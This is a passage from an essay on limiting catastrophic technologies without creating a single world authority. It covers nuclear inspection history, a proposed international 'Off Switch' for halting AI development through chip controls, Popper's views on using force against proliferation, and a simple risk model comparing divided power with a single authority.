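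During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In response, the agency introduced a new agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access and let them look for undeclared nuclear work, but only in countries that accepted it.

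In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false, but the inspectors could not stop it from building a bomb. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspections can also break down after years of access, as they did in Iran. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer verify its stock of enriched uranium.

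Rivals can also inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and distrusted each other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Neither country gave up its independence, and each has a strong reason to look for cheating by the other. But the agreement was much easier to reach because both governments had already decided against an arms race.

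Barnett and Scher propose a comparable arrangement for AI, an international "Off Switch" that would give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. Controls on specialised chips would be an important part of it. They expect that governments would eventually have to use it to halt development for a long time, perhaps decades. They rate the danger of harmful lock-in as medium under this plan and under light regulation, and as high under an American project to control AI alone. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that an agreement among rivals might add less danger of tyranny than one rival's victory would.

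Countries might even restrain one another without a shared institution, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that got too far ahead. This would keep power divided, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. It would work only while each country could see what the others were doing and interfere.

A body with one task can still acquire very broad powers if the task is hard enough. Uranium enrichment needs special plants, so nuclear inspectors can leave most buildings alone. If somebody could make a pathogen in any ordinary laboratory, inspectors looking for it would need the right to enter every such laboratory, and homes too if people could make it there.

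### Popper's exception

Inspectors who find a weapon need somebody to act on their reports, and Popper supported the use of force. *All Life is Problem Solving* (Popper, 2001) reprints an April 1992 interview with Der Spiegel in which he said that nothing was then more important than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which he believed people were already trading on the black market. "We should not shrink from waging war for peace", he said, and he wanted "a kind of task force of the civilized world" to act against dictators who tried to build the bomb.

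The founder of the open-society argument allowed an exception for weapons that might destroy everyone. This fits his earlier support for international institutions against aggression. He also took extinction seriously, and said that some microbe might finish humanity off at any time. He expected civilised states to work together, and wanted Russia and its military to help bring the weapons under control, but he did not ask for a world government.

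Popper soon widened his exception. In March 1993, *Political guru urges Balkan air attacks* (Oulton, 1993) reported that he wanted intervention to stop the war in the former Yugoslavia. That September, in *We Are in Danger of a Third World War*, Popper (1993) argued that peace must be backed by weapons for the same reason that police need them. He regretted that the United Nations could intervene only if both Russia and the West agreed. He mentioned a possible nuclear threat from the Balkans, but his main reason for intervening was the massacres. The moral case for stopping them was strong, but they did not threaten civilization, so Bostrom's argument does not support a force meant to stop them.

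Popper's reasoning also contained a factual mistake. He told Der Spiegel that 36 of the enormous hydrogen bombs Andrei Sakharov had helped to design had reached Cuba in 1962, but the missiles there carried far smaller warheads. A similar mistake about weapons can start a war. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, partly because they believed Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons, but they found no active programme.

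The inspectors were right because they were independent of the governments that wanted to invade, but they could not stop those governments. A fallibilist who accepts Popper's exception should therefore want the people who assess the evidence to be separate from those who command the force. Even this separation would delay the use of force, and if a weapon could kill everyone within days, a correct assessment might come too late.

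### Too weak or too strong

Someone who fears defection can point out that each of these controls has let something through or probably would. If anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, there would be no special supply to withhold, perhaps no defence to build first, and no reason for an attacker to go anywhere inspectors were watching. Even a system that detected only that bomb would have to monitor every kitchen. Limited controls work best against dangers that have a bottleneck, and some dangers may not have one.

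Fixing these weaknesses could create the single authority that the controls were meant to avoid. North Korea got the bomb because it could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nobody was prepared to fight a war to stop it. An agency that could prevent every such departure would need enough force behind it to defeat any country, including those that already have nuclear weapons. It might promise to use that force only against terminal weapons, but no country would be strong enough to hold it to the promise, so on this view it would already be a single authority, whatever its official task.

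This objection is much stronger against armies than against supply controls. Soldiers can arrest a journalist or cancel an election, which a company can't do by refusing to sell someone DNA. A pluralist can therefore accept quite strict controls that withhold one dangerous thing, while insisting that any force behind them come from several countries that must agree each time they use it. The drawback is that these countries may sometimes disagree when they should act.

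Even imperfect controls could greatly extend the time for which divided power remains the safer choice. In the simple model of yearly and initial risks, the single authority became safer after about 41 years if the plural world's hazard stayed at 1 per cent a year. Controls that halved the hazard would extend this to about 83 years, or to about 69 if the controls themselves had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of growing into permanent misrule.
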